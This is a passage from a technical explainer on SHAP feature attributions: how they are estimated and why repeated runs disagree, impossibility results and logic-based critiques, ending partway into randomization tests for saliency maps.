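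But a scientist who can choose the model may not need the conditional rule. In the leukaemia experiment, Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model with a penalty that spreads weight over correlated genes. The marginal rule applied to this model identified the relevant genes about as well as the conditional rule applied to the original model. Training the new model took seconds, while the preparatory calculation for the conditional rule took six hours.

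To work out how the model's prediction would change if someone changed a feature in the world, we need the causal rule and knowledge of causes that the data alone can't provide.

Another option is to report correlated features as a group instead of dividing credit between them. In the example with two identical features, the SHAP values add up to 0.5 under both rules and for both models, so the disagreement disappears. Aas and colleagues did this with a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. They sorted the features into 12 groups by correlation and added up the SHAP values in each group.

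Adding up the values within each group afterwards doesn't always remove the disagreement between the marginal and conditional rules. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk the most under the conditional rule and lowered it the most under the marginal rule. A more thorough approach treats each group as a single feature from the start, so its members are always present or absent together. The calculation then never combines one customer's average balance with another's maximum balance. If the groups are independent of each other, the two rules give the same answer.

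Grouping loses detail, since an applicant who learns that her "account history" counted against her doesn't know which part of it to change. Grouping also works best when correlations fall into clear clusters, as they did in the mortgage data. When many features are weakly correlated with many others, as in the Bank of England simulation, any grouping leaves some correlation between the groups. Cickovic and Serafino note that defining sensible groups can then become a research task in itself.

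## Estimating SHAP values for a real model

Once an analyst has decided how to fill in absent features, the remaining problem is the number of coalitions, which doubles with each extra feature. A model with 20 features has 2^20 = 1,048,576 coalitions. Computing exact SHAP values for one applicant under the marginal rule with 100 background rows therefore takes about 105 million model runs, or 29 hours at one millisecond per run.

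Some estimators avoid most of the computation by sampling the coalitions. They work on any model, but two runs can give different answers. Others use the structure of one kind of model, such as a decision tree. Chen and colleagues compared 24 algorithms and describe the specialised ones as significantly faster.

### Sampling orders

The most direct estimator averages over a few random feature orders instead of all of them. It starts from a background row, replaces its values with the applicant's one at a time in a random order, and records how much each replacement changes the prediction. It repeats this for every background row and several orders, then averages the changes for each feature. Completeness holds with any number of orders, because the changes in each order add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the background row's.

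The open-source SHAP library goes through each sampled order of features forwards and then backwards. If the model combines at most two features at a time, one such pair of passes gives the exact answer. In the sickness score, for example, the whole 8-point reduction is assigned to whichever symptom comes second, so reversing the order assigns it to the other symptom. For models that combine more features, some sampling error remains, and halving it requires four times as many orders.

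One pair of passes evaluates 2 × (features + 1) coalitions, or 42 for a model with 20 features. Ten pairs with 100 background rows therefore take 42,000 model runs instead of 105 million.

The default value function is the marginal rule. Users may not notice that the standard SHAP routine for background data uses at most 100 rows, even if they supply 10,000. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the version released in May 2026 began logging a message when this happens. In R, *permshap* gives exact values for up to eight features. With more features, it samples until the values are precise enough and reports standard errors.

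### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted regression can also produce SHAP values. Kernel SHAP lists coalitions as rows of a table, with a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for each one absent, and calculates the model's average output for each row. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving each coalition the weight

weight = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where n is the number of features, s is the number in the coalition, and C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, the weights are:

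- one feature present: 3 / (4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25
- two features present: 3 / (6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125
- three features present: 3 / (4 × 3 × 1) = 0.25

Small and large coalitions get the most weight because they isolate single features. A coalition of one feature shows what that feature does alone, and a coalition missing one feature shows what the missing feature adds to all the others. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the SHAP values to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

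If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the SHAP values for the chosen value function. The SHAP library again uses the marginal rule for this function. By default, it evaluates 2,048 coalitions plus two per feature, which covers every coalition for up to 11 features but only 0.2% of them for 20.

Kernel SHAP's default feature selection can also mislead. Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, it has selected ten features and given the rest a value of zero. Every explanation of a model with 20 features will therefore contain at least ten zeros unless the analyst changes the setting. The model may still use the features with zeros, but their credit goes to the ten selected features because the total still has to match the prediction.

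Newer estimators choose coalitions more carefully. In a 20-feature model, the 20 coalitions with one feature have about five times the total weight of the 184,756 coalitions with ten. Leverage SHAP, which Christopher Musco and Teal Witter published in 2025, samples every coalition size about equally often and corrects for the sampling in the regression. They proved that the number of coalitions it needs for a guaranteed accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Better sampling of coalitions does not reduce error from the background data, however.

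### Tree SHAP

Decision trees allow exact SHAP values because each leaf depends on only a few features. Suppose a tree predicts a 10% risk of default for borrowers with at most two late payments. For borrowers with more, it predicts 40% if their debt is above $15,000 and 20% otherwise. The applicant has three late payments and $20,000 of debt, so her predicted risk is 40%. The background is a single borrower with one late payment and $10,000 of debt, whose predicted risk is 10%.

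An input that mixes their values reaches the 40% leaf only if both values are the applicant's. It reaches the 20% leaf only if the late payments are hers and the debt is the other borrower's. Whenever the late payments are his, it reaches the 10% leaf. Each leaf is therefore a small game with a simple solution:

| Leaf | Credit to late payments | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +20 | +20 |
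| 20% | +10 | −10 |
| 10% | −10 | 0 |
| Total | +20 | +10 |

Averaging over the two orders gives the same totals, and they add up to the 30-point difference between the borrowers. Shapley values add across games, so Tree SHAP can solve each leaf separately, sum the results over all leaves and trees, and average over the background rows. A model with 500 trees of 32 leaves each and 100 background rows needs 1.6 million of these small calculations. The work grows in proportion to the number of leaves and background rows, and modestly with tree depth, instead of doubling with every feature.

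Even exact SHAP values depend on the value function, and the SHAP library chooses one based on whether the analyst supplies background data. With background data, it uses the marginal rule. Without it, the library follows both branches whenever a split tests an absent feature, and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. This *path-dependent* rule mixes the conditional and marginal rules. In the example, if only late payments are known, the weights at the debt split come from borrowers with more than two late payments, as under the conditional rule. If only debt is known, the weights at the first split come from all borrowers regardless of debt, as under the marginal rule. Two analysts can therefore get different exact values for the same applicant because only one of them supplied background data.

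Tree SHAP can also separate interactions between pairs of features from their individual effects. For the patient with both symptoms, each SHAP value of +1 splits into +5 for the symptom itself and −4 for its half of the interaction. The shapiq library, which uses the path-dependent rule by default, extends this to larger combinations. Its version that uses background data calculates exact interactions of any order for trees. The results can become harder to read than to compute, since 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

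### Neural networks and long inputs

Deep SHAP breaks a neural network into components simple enough to solve exactly, then passes credit backwards through them from the output. It uses background data to represent absent inputs. Combining exact answers for the components doesn't give an exact answer for the network, and SHAP's *API Reference* describes the method as "meant to approximate" SHAP values.

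Suppose a unit adds two inputs, subtracts 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative. With inputs of 1 and 2 and a baseline of zeros, the output is 2. Deep SHAP splits this in proportion to the inputs, into 0.67 and 1.33. The exact SHAP values are 0.5 and 1.5, because the smaller input adds nothing when it is introduced first. Both pairs add up to 2, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the error.

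FastSHAP instead trains a second network to output SHAP values directly. Training minimises Kernel SHAP's regression error over many cases and random coalitions, so it doesn't require correct SHAP values to be calculated in advance. The original version uses a value function that estimates conditional averages. After training, each explanation takes a single pass through the network. The SHAP values are approximate, and repeating the calculation can't reveal an error because the network always gives the same output for the same case.

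Long inputs require fewer, larger features. To explain how models answer questions about videos, Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, treated each word and each video frame as one feature. They replaced absent words with spaces and absent frames with blank ones, which amounts to using a baseline. Inputs had up to 180 frames plus the text, so they estimated the values by sampling, but even with sampling, the computation required limited them to 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets.

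The SHAP library can also group features to limit which coalitions it evaluates. The resulting attributions, called *Owen values*, divide credit between groups and then within each group. With 20 features in five groups of four, an exact calculation needs 1,152 coalitions instead of 1,048,576. But Owen values generally differ from SHAP values, so this reduction comes from calculating a different quantity.

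### Why repeated runs disagree

SHAP values can change because the estimator sampled different coalitions, the software drew different background rows, or someone retrained the model. An exact estimator removes only the variation from sampling coalitions.

The loan formula shows how much background data can matter. The SHAP value of debt is 0.5 × (20 − average debt), with debt in thousands of dollars. If debts have a standard deviation of $10,000, the average of 100 sampled rows is typically off by $1,000, which changes the SHAP value of debt by 0.5 points. If late payments have a standard deviation of 1.5, their SHAP value typically changes by 0.3 points. The applicant's SHAP values were +5 for debt and +4 for late payments, so if these errors are independent, late payments rank above debt in about 4% of samples.

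In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how SHAP explanations changed between runs for five kinds of model on four datasets. They explained each test case five times with the trained model fixed, drawing 100 new background rows each time. Separately, they kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the model with new random seeds. Kernel SHAP used up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition on the three datasets with ten or fewer features. On those datasets, changes with a fixed model should come from the background rows.

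The model whose explanations changed most was FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. This is how often two explanations of the same prediction by the same trained model had different features in the top three:

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Top three differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |

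On Give Me Some Credit, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. The SHAP values changed little, but many were so close together that small changes reordered them. Rankings also varied for confident predictions. For one confident loan refusal, one run gave credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons, while another gave savings, checking account status and credit history.

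Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than changing the background rows did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. This is plausible because models trained on a few hundred cases vary more when retrained.

Choosing background rows that better resemble the full dataset helped only partly, reducing changes in the top feature on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0%. For larger problems, the SHAP documentation suggests replacing the rows with the centres of clusters of similar cases. This made repeated runs agree much more closely with each other, but their results differed from the explanation that used all the background data. For a decision tree on the same dataset, 89% of the cluster-based explanations had a different top three features from that full-data explanation, compared with 6% of those using randomly chosen rows.

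With 100 rows, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases once. Using 1,000 rows would cut the sampling error to about a third but require about ten times as much computation.

### Why no ranking can suit every model

Retraining is a different problem, because two models can use correlated features differently while predicting equally well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can then have all three of these properties:

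- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- Stable: it is the same for every model.
- Complete: it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the prediction.)

To prove this, suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, and that one good model relies more on income while another relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say income above the ratio. A stable ranking then keeps that order for both models, which is unfaithful to the model that relies more on the ratio. The opposite order would be unfaithful to the model that relies more on income.

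Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The proof shows that the conclusion follows if equally good models disagree, but not that a particular lender's models do. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. When two features are correlated in boosted trees, the one that the first tree happens to use captures information they share, leaving less for the other. At a correlation of 0.9, their simplest formula predicts 5.3 times as many splits on the early feature as on the other, but they measured ratios of only 1.3 to 2.5.

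Despite the theorem, a lender can faithfully explain the model it used to refuse someone a loan, since that explanation need not hold for other models. The theorem matters when someone retrains a model and expects the same reasons, or treats one model's ranking as a fact about borrowers.

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging the sizes of their SHAP values. In simulations with correlated features, SHAP values from two single models ranked a correlated pair in opposite orders 16% to 19% of the time. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to between 3% and 4%. Recalculating SHAP values on resampled data for one model didn't help, because it left the model unchanged.

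Some pairs need many more models. For a 5% chance of getting the order wrong, the required number is about

2.71 × (standard deviation of the difference / average difference)²

For two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset, the average difference was 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives about 120 models. With 25 models, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time. Caraker and colleagues claim in their summary that the flip rate is below 1% with 25 or more models, but their own results contradict this.

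Averaging loses completeness, because interchangeable features should tie. It also loses faithfulness to the model that scored the applicant. A lender could restore faithfulness by scoring applicants with the average prediction of all 25 models. If the lender uses the same background data throughout, the average of the models' signed SHAP values is exactly the SHAP value for that combined score.

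### Checking an explanation before reporting it

1. Check completeness. Add the SHAP values to the average prediction and compare the total with the model's output in the same units. The SHAP library explains XGBoost classifiers in log-odds by default, so the total won't match a probability until someone converts it. A mismatch points to a bug or the wrong units, but a match says little about sampling error because several estimators force the total to be right.

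2. Repeat the explanation at least five times with new coalitions and the same background rows, then with new background rows. Tree SHAP needs only the second test. Check that changing the seed really changes the coalitions, because Hwang and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP's seed had no effect on this when it sampled them. If the explanation is meant to hold for retrained models, retrain and repeat.

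3. Report an interval for each SHAP value and for each difference that the ranking depends on. Suppose debt exceeds late payments by 1.3, 0.3, 1.8, 0.7 and 0.9 points in five runs. The average difference is 1.0, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 1.7, so the lender has reasonable grounds for putting debt first. Check what a published interval refers to. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, print intervals beside a SHAP ranking, but these describe the coefficients of a separate linear model.

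4. Withhold any ranking that changes between runs or whose interval for the difference includes zero, and report the features as tied. Five matching runs are weak evidence of stability. If one run in ten reverses the order, there is still a 59% chance that five runs will all show the usual one.

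## Reading SHAP values: which conclusions follow and which do not

The loan applicant's SHAP value for debt was +5. If this value was calculated correctly, it means that her $20,000 of debt added 5 percentage points to this model's prediction, relative to the average applicant in the background data and averaged over all orders of revealing the features. The statement is incomplete without the model, the background data and the value function, because changing any of them can change the number.

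Two more conclusions are safe. The SHAP values for all her features add up to the 8 points between her prediction and the average. And if a feature's SHAP value isn't zero under the marginal rule, the model must respond to that feature for at least some inputs. A model that ignored debt would give the same output whatever debt the analyst filled in, so debt's SHAP value would be zero. This second conclusion doesn't follow under the conditional rule, which can give a nonzero SHAP value to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses.

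### Positive values and the effect of an increase

A SHAP value compares a feature's actual value with its values in the background data, so a positive SHAP value does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output. In the sickness score, fever gets +1, yet removing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5. Someone deciding what to change needs to compare the actual value with a new one.

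This reading can fail even for the loan formula. An applicant who owes $5,000, half the average, gets a SHAP value of 0.5 × (5 − 10) = −2.5 for debt, but borrowing another $1,000 would still raise her risk by half a point. In a linear model, the reader can correct for this by dividing the SHAP value by the feature's difference from its mean. Here −2.5 / −5 gives 0.5, the weight of debt in the formula.

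The correction doesn't work for curves. Take the model f(x) = x² − x and a case with x = 1, and suppose that in the background data x has a mean of 0 and x² has a mean of 0.6. Then:

- prediction: 1 − 1 = 0
- average prediction: 0.6 − 0 = 0.6
- SHAP value of x: 0 − 0.6 = −0.6
- slope at x = 1: 2 × 1 − 1 = +1

Because x is the only feature, its SHAP value is the whole difference between the prediction and the average. That value is negative, but raising x from 1 to 1.1 would raise the output from 0 to 0.11. The curve is lowest at x = 0.5, so the output is rising at x = 1, though it is still below average. A credit model could have a similar curve if risk were high both for people who have never borrowed and for those who have borrowed up to their limit.

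In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues show that such cases are common even among very simple models. Suppose we replace x² with ax², where a is drawn from the standard normal distribution, and keep the same background data. The SHAP value and the slope then have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a wider family of such curves, the signs disagree between 25% and 50% of the time.

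### Values of zero

Under the marginal rule, a feature that the model ignores always gets a SHAP value of zero, but a feature with a value of zero may still affect the model's output. An applicant who owes exactly the average $10,000 gets 0 for debt, although each further $1,000 would add half a point to her risk. A feature can also get zero because it raises the output in some coalitions and lowers it in others by the same amount.

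According to Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers have made this mistake in published work. They cite Liu and colleagues, who used Shapley values to examine which patients cancer trials should admit. Liu's team took values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. That may be true of those criteria, but effects that cancel out would also give values close to zero. Dropping a criterion and recalculating the result would be a more direct check.

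### Large values and causes in the world

A large SHAP value doesn't show that a feature causes the real outcome. The calculation uses the model, the case and the background data, but not the record of who defaulted. A model trained on randomly shuffled outcomes would still have SHAP values that add up to the difference between its prediction for the case and its average prediction on the background data.

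The model is trained on outcomes, but that training doesn't show which features cause them. If late payments and defaults both result from lost jobs, abolishing late fees won't reduce defaults, and the lender can't tell from a SHAP value of +4 for late payments whether lost jobs explain both.

A cause can also have a SHAP value of zero. The interest rate might be the main reason people default, but if every loan in the records carries 12% interest, each borrower's rate equals the average, so the marginal rule assigns the rate a value of zero.

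Marginal SHAP values support causal claims about how the entries affect the model's output, but the lender needs other evidence to claim that something causes borrowers to default. For instance, it could offer debt relief to randomly chosen borrowers and compare their default rate with everyone else's. A feature's high rank in one model isn't evidence of a cause either, since an equally accurate model may rank correlated features differently.

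### The impossibility theorem

Readers might hope to avoid mistakes about direction and about zero by interpreting the numbers more cleverly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no way of interpreting them works for every model. Their theorem covers all attribution methods that are both complete, in the usual sense, and linear. *Linearity* concerns models that add up one curve per feature. It requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole model. For such a model, the two properties together give

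attribution of debt = curve at her debt − average of the curve over the background data

SHAP with the marginal rule has both properties. *Integrated gradients*, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, has them too. Bilodeau and colleagues expected a similar result for the conditional rule but left it to later work.

Now imagine a reader who sees only the attributions and has to decide whether risk rises or falls with debt near the applicant's current level. *Specificity* is the chance that the reader answers "rises" when it does rise, and *sensitivity* is the chance that the reader answers "falls" when it does fall. Both refer to the worst case among all models that behave in the stated way. The theorem is

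specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing does equally well. Tossing a coin gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, and always answering "falls" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The theorem also holds for other pairs of behaviours, such as "responds to debt" and "doesn't respond".

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the case but have the same attribution. Here is a small version in which debt is the only feature:

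| Debt | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| $20,000 | 20% | 20% |
| $25,000 | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| $40,000 | 10% | 10% |

The applicant owes $20,000, and the background data contain one borrower who owes $20,000 and one who owes $40,000. Both models have an average prediction of 15%, so debt gets a SHAP value of +5 in both. More debt would raise her risk in model A and lower it in model B, but a reader who sees only the +5 can't tell the models apart. If the reader answers "her risk would fall" with probability p and "her risk would rise" otherwise, the answer is right with probability p for model B and 1 − p for model A, so the average accuracy across the two models is 50% whatever p is.

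The attribution can also change when the model's predictions near the applicant stay the same. If both models predicted 30% for the borrower who owes $40,000, the average would be 25% and debt's attribution would be −5. In general, changing the model's predictions far from the applicant can give a feature any attribution without changing how the model behaves nearby.

This construction needs a class of models rich enough to allow almost any behaviour near the case and still let the curve bend elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks are rich enough. The background data must also contain values outside the neighbourhood of the case, though a single such training example can be enough.

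The theorem doesn't cover linear models because their slopes are constant, which is also why dividing a feature's SHAP value by its distance from the mean recovers its weight. Nor does it cover yes-or-no features, which have no intermediate values, although the sickness score shows that people can misread those too. A lender could rule out model B by training only models in which more debt never lowers risk, but then the direction of debt's effect would be known without SHAP values.

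The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. It depends only on the model's behaviour at the case itself, so it is +0.5 per $1,000 in model A and −0.5 in model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether the output responds to a feature, while SHAP can fail to show this however small the change is.

### Experiments with trained networks

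The theorem is about the worst case, and the networks people actually train might be better behaved. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, with subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were collections of images. They then tried to answer two questions about each network from the attributions for 20 test examples:

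- Recourse: would raising a feature increase the output more than lowering it?
- Spurious features: is the output sensitive to this feature?

The researchers found the right answers by running the network on 20 copies of the example, with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They counted the network as sensitive to the feature if its output varied more than in 80% of comparable tests on other examples. For images, they treated each pixel as a feature and tested a sample of ten pixels.

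SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The simpler methods, gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks for tabular data were simple enough for the gradient to remain a good guide some distance from the input being explained. But the simpler methods also failed in many cases, and nobody could have known in advance which method would work. On images, every method was close to chance.

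The recourse test was a little unfair to SHAP. Its rule was that raising a feature would raise the output whenever the feature's attribution was above some threshold. Many people read SHAP values this way, but the rule ignores whether the feature is above or below its average. Even on a linear model, SHAP would score near chance on this test if feature values were spread evenly around their means, although a reader who knew the means could work out every weight from the SHAP values. The recourse results are therefore stronger evidence against this reading than against the values.

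This criticism applies less to the spurious-feature test, because it used only the size of the attribution. For images, the researchers had to use an approximation of SHAP that blocks out groups of pixels, which may have worsened its results on single pixels. But the gradients were exact, and they did no better than SHAP.

### Querying the model directly

Someone who wants to know how a model responds to debt can change the debt entry and run the model again. At $25,000, model A gives 22.5% and model B gives 17.5%, which answers the question that the SHAP value couldn't. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a precise question and choosing a method that answers it. They also analyse a simple test of whether a model responds to a feature at all. The analyst draws n random values of the feature from the range of interest, runs the model on each and concludes that the feature matters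 if the output ever changes.

This test never gives a false alarm. If the output changes over at least a share p of the range, the chance of missing it is at most

(1 − p)^n

When p is 5%, 90 runs miss the change less than 1% of the time. If the output can change steeply within a narrow range, p is smaller and the test needs more runs.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of an analyst who wants to know whether changing the pixels of a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray by 5% would shift the model's output by more than 1%. For models whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect such a shift over 90% of the time, which takes 20 seconds at one millisecond per run.

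Changing one feature at a time can mislead when either of two features is enough for a result. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than two late payments or more than $15,000 of debt. The loan applicant has three late payments and owes $20,000, so she would still be refused if she corrected only one, and she might conclude that neither matters. SHAP would normally credit both, because it also considers inputs in which one of them is absent. She would have to change both features together to find this out by querying the model.

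### The objection from logic

*Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) argues that SHAP can assign zero to the one feature that determines a prediction and nonzero values to features that make no difference to it. Marques-Silva and Huang call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at the case's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient set with no unnecessary members, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

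Their example is a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a college student will take up:

- Honours students: 1
- Other students in the arts: 7 if they come from an urban home, 4 if they don't
- Other students in the humanities or sciences: 0

The case to explain is an honours student from an urban home who studies sciences, so the prediction is 1. Her honours status alone guarantees this, whatever her home or field, so it is the only relevant feature.

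To calculate SHAP values, Marques-Silva and Huang treat all 12 combinations of features as equally likely, which gives an average prediction of about 1.42. If we know only that she comes from an urban home, the average is 1.67. If we know that she studies sciences but not whether she is an honours student, it is 0.5. Once we know that she is an honours student, it is 1. The six orders are:

| Order | Honours adds | Urban home adds | Sciences adds |
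|---|---|---|---|
| Honours, home, field | −0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Honours, field, home | −0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Home, honours, field | −0.67 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Home, field, honours | +0.50 | +0.25 | −1.17 |
| Field, honours, home | +0.50 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Field, home, honours | +0.50 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Average | 0 | +0.08 | −0.50 |

Her honours status lowers the estimate in three of the six orders and raises it in the other three. These changes cancel exactly, so honours status gets no credit. Her field of study gets the most credit.

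If the predictions for arts students without honours were 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7, the SHAP values would be 0.28 for honours, 0.03 for an urban home and −0.22 for sciences. Honours status would then rank first, although no prediction for an honours or science student would have changed. As in the impossibility theorem, the model's behaviour far from the case being explained determines the attribution.

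The problem also occurs in models that predict continuous values rather than a few separate ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, constructed such models, including smooth ones, in which the relevant feature has a SHAP value of zero and the irrelevant feature has a nonzero value.

Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common such cases are by checking every possible yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features. In about 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. The problem is less frequent when counted by input. The totals in Marques-Silva's *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) imply that it happened for about 10% of all inputs. An irrelevant feature ranked above all the others for fewer than 0.2%. Most of these functions look nothing like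 a trained model, so the rates in practice could be higher or lower.

### Corrected scores

The critics' remedy keeps Shapley's formula but uses a different value function, which Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, built into a tool called nuSHAP:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

For the honours student, every coalition that includes honours status has value 1 and every other coalition has value 0. Honours status therefore adds 1 in every order, and the corrected scores are 1, 0 and 0. These scores stay the same when the predictions for arts students change. An irrelevant feature always gets zero, because adding it to a coalition never creates a guarantee.

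For a complex model, checking whether a coalition guarantees a prediction can take far too long. nuSHAP instead checks whether any case in a sample contradicts the guarantee, so its reliability depends on the sample. If nobody else in the lender's sample shares any of the applicant's exact values, no case can contradict the claim that any single feature, such as her income, guarantees her refusal. Every feature then gets equal credit regardless of how the model uses it, as also happens under the conditional rule.

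Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, measuring the overlap between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on census data and zero on handwritten digits. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools.

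In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva takes this comparison as proof that SHAP's results are of very poor quality, but the tools estimate different quantities and could disagree even if both were perfectly accurate. Errors from sampling coalitions can't explain the disagreement on four of the datasets, including the irises and the census data, because the researchers used SHAP's exact algorithm on those.

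### Two different quantities

Marques-Silva blames only the value function, not Shapley's theory. One can therefore reply that SHAP and the corrected scores measure different things. SHAP divides up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, while the corrected scores divide up responsibility for guaranteeing the prediction.

Learning that the student studies sciences lowers the expected number of activities from 1.42 to 0.5, because it rules out the arts students with predictions of 4 or 7. Her SHAP value of −0.5 for sciences correctly reflects this. It is misleading only to someone who wants to know which features settle her prediction. The model does use field of study, which is "irrelevant" only in the sense that it makes no difference to the prediction for an honours student.

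Even with this answer, it is wrong to call SHAP values "importance" without saying what kind. A student who wanted a different prediction would get no help from a list that ranks her field first and her honours status last.

The corrected scores can be just as unhelpful for other purposes. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 19.5%, and the applicant's risk is 20%. No two of her three features guarantee the refusal. With her late payments and debt fixed, for instance, an income above $65,000 would get her the loan. Only all three together guarantee it, so late payments, debt and income each get a corrected score of 1/3. Her SHAP values for them, +4, +5 and −1, show that her late payments and debt put her above the average risk and that her income slightly reduced it. The three equal scores leave this out.

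## Running randomization tests on saliency maps

A person can check the honours student's attributions by hand because her model has only three features, but nobody can do this for a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels and a network with millions of weights. A *randomization test* is a simpler check of whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned. The tester replaces the network's weights or its training labels with random ones, makes the map again and looks for a change.

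### The maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested seven main kinds of map. In the formulas below, x is the image, S is the network's score for one class, and ∂S/∂x is the gradient of that score at each pixel.

The *gradient* map is the simplest:

map = ∂S/∂x

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justified gradient saliency maps by comparison with a linear model, where a large weight marks an important pixel. Near any one image, a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. A colour pixel has three gradients, for red, green and blue, and they plotted the largest absolute value.

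*Gradient times input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value:

map = x × ∂S/∂x

Multiplying a pixel's gradient by its value estimates how much the score would drop if the pixel were set to zero, according to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly with the pixel's value.

*Integrated gradients* use a baseline x̄, usually a black image:

map = (x − x̄) × average of ∂S/∂x along the straight line from x̄ to x

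Averaging the gradients handles outputs that level off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in output. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to estimate the average.

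Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, as SHAP values do, but the two can differ even with the same baseline. For a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the smaller input, while SHAP splits it equally.

For *SmoothGrad*, the formula is:

map = average of ∂S/∂x over copies of x with random noise added

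In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that a pixel's gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person, so the average gradient over noisy copies of an image may be more meaningful than the gradient of the image alone. They recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

*Guided backpropagation* alters how the gradient is calculated. A network works out its gradient backwards, from the score down to the pixels, through units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The true gradient passes only through units that were on (above zero) for this image. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also block the gradient wherever the value arriving from above is negative:

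value passed down = value from above, if that is positive and the unit was on; otherwise 0

The result gives cleaner pictures, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that it is no longer a true gradient and can't identify what counts against a class.

*GradCAM* starts from the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid A that records where its pattern appears. GradCAM weights each grid by its average gradient and adds the grids up:

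weight of grid k = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all positions

map = sum of (weight of grid k × Aₖ), with negative totals set to 0

The GradCAM map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for two common networks, so the software enlarges it to fit the image. *Guided GradCAM* multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced both methods. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation drew fine detail but gave nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog". GradCAM separated the animals but couldn't show details such as the cat's stripes. Guided GradCAM was meant to separate the animals and show the fine detail.

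### The two tests

The weight test of Adebayo and colleagues needs a trained network and a set of images:

1. Make a map for each image.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the maps again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, leaving the layers above it random, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new maps are to the originals.

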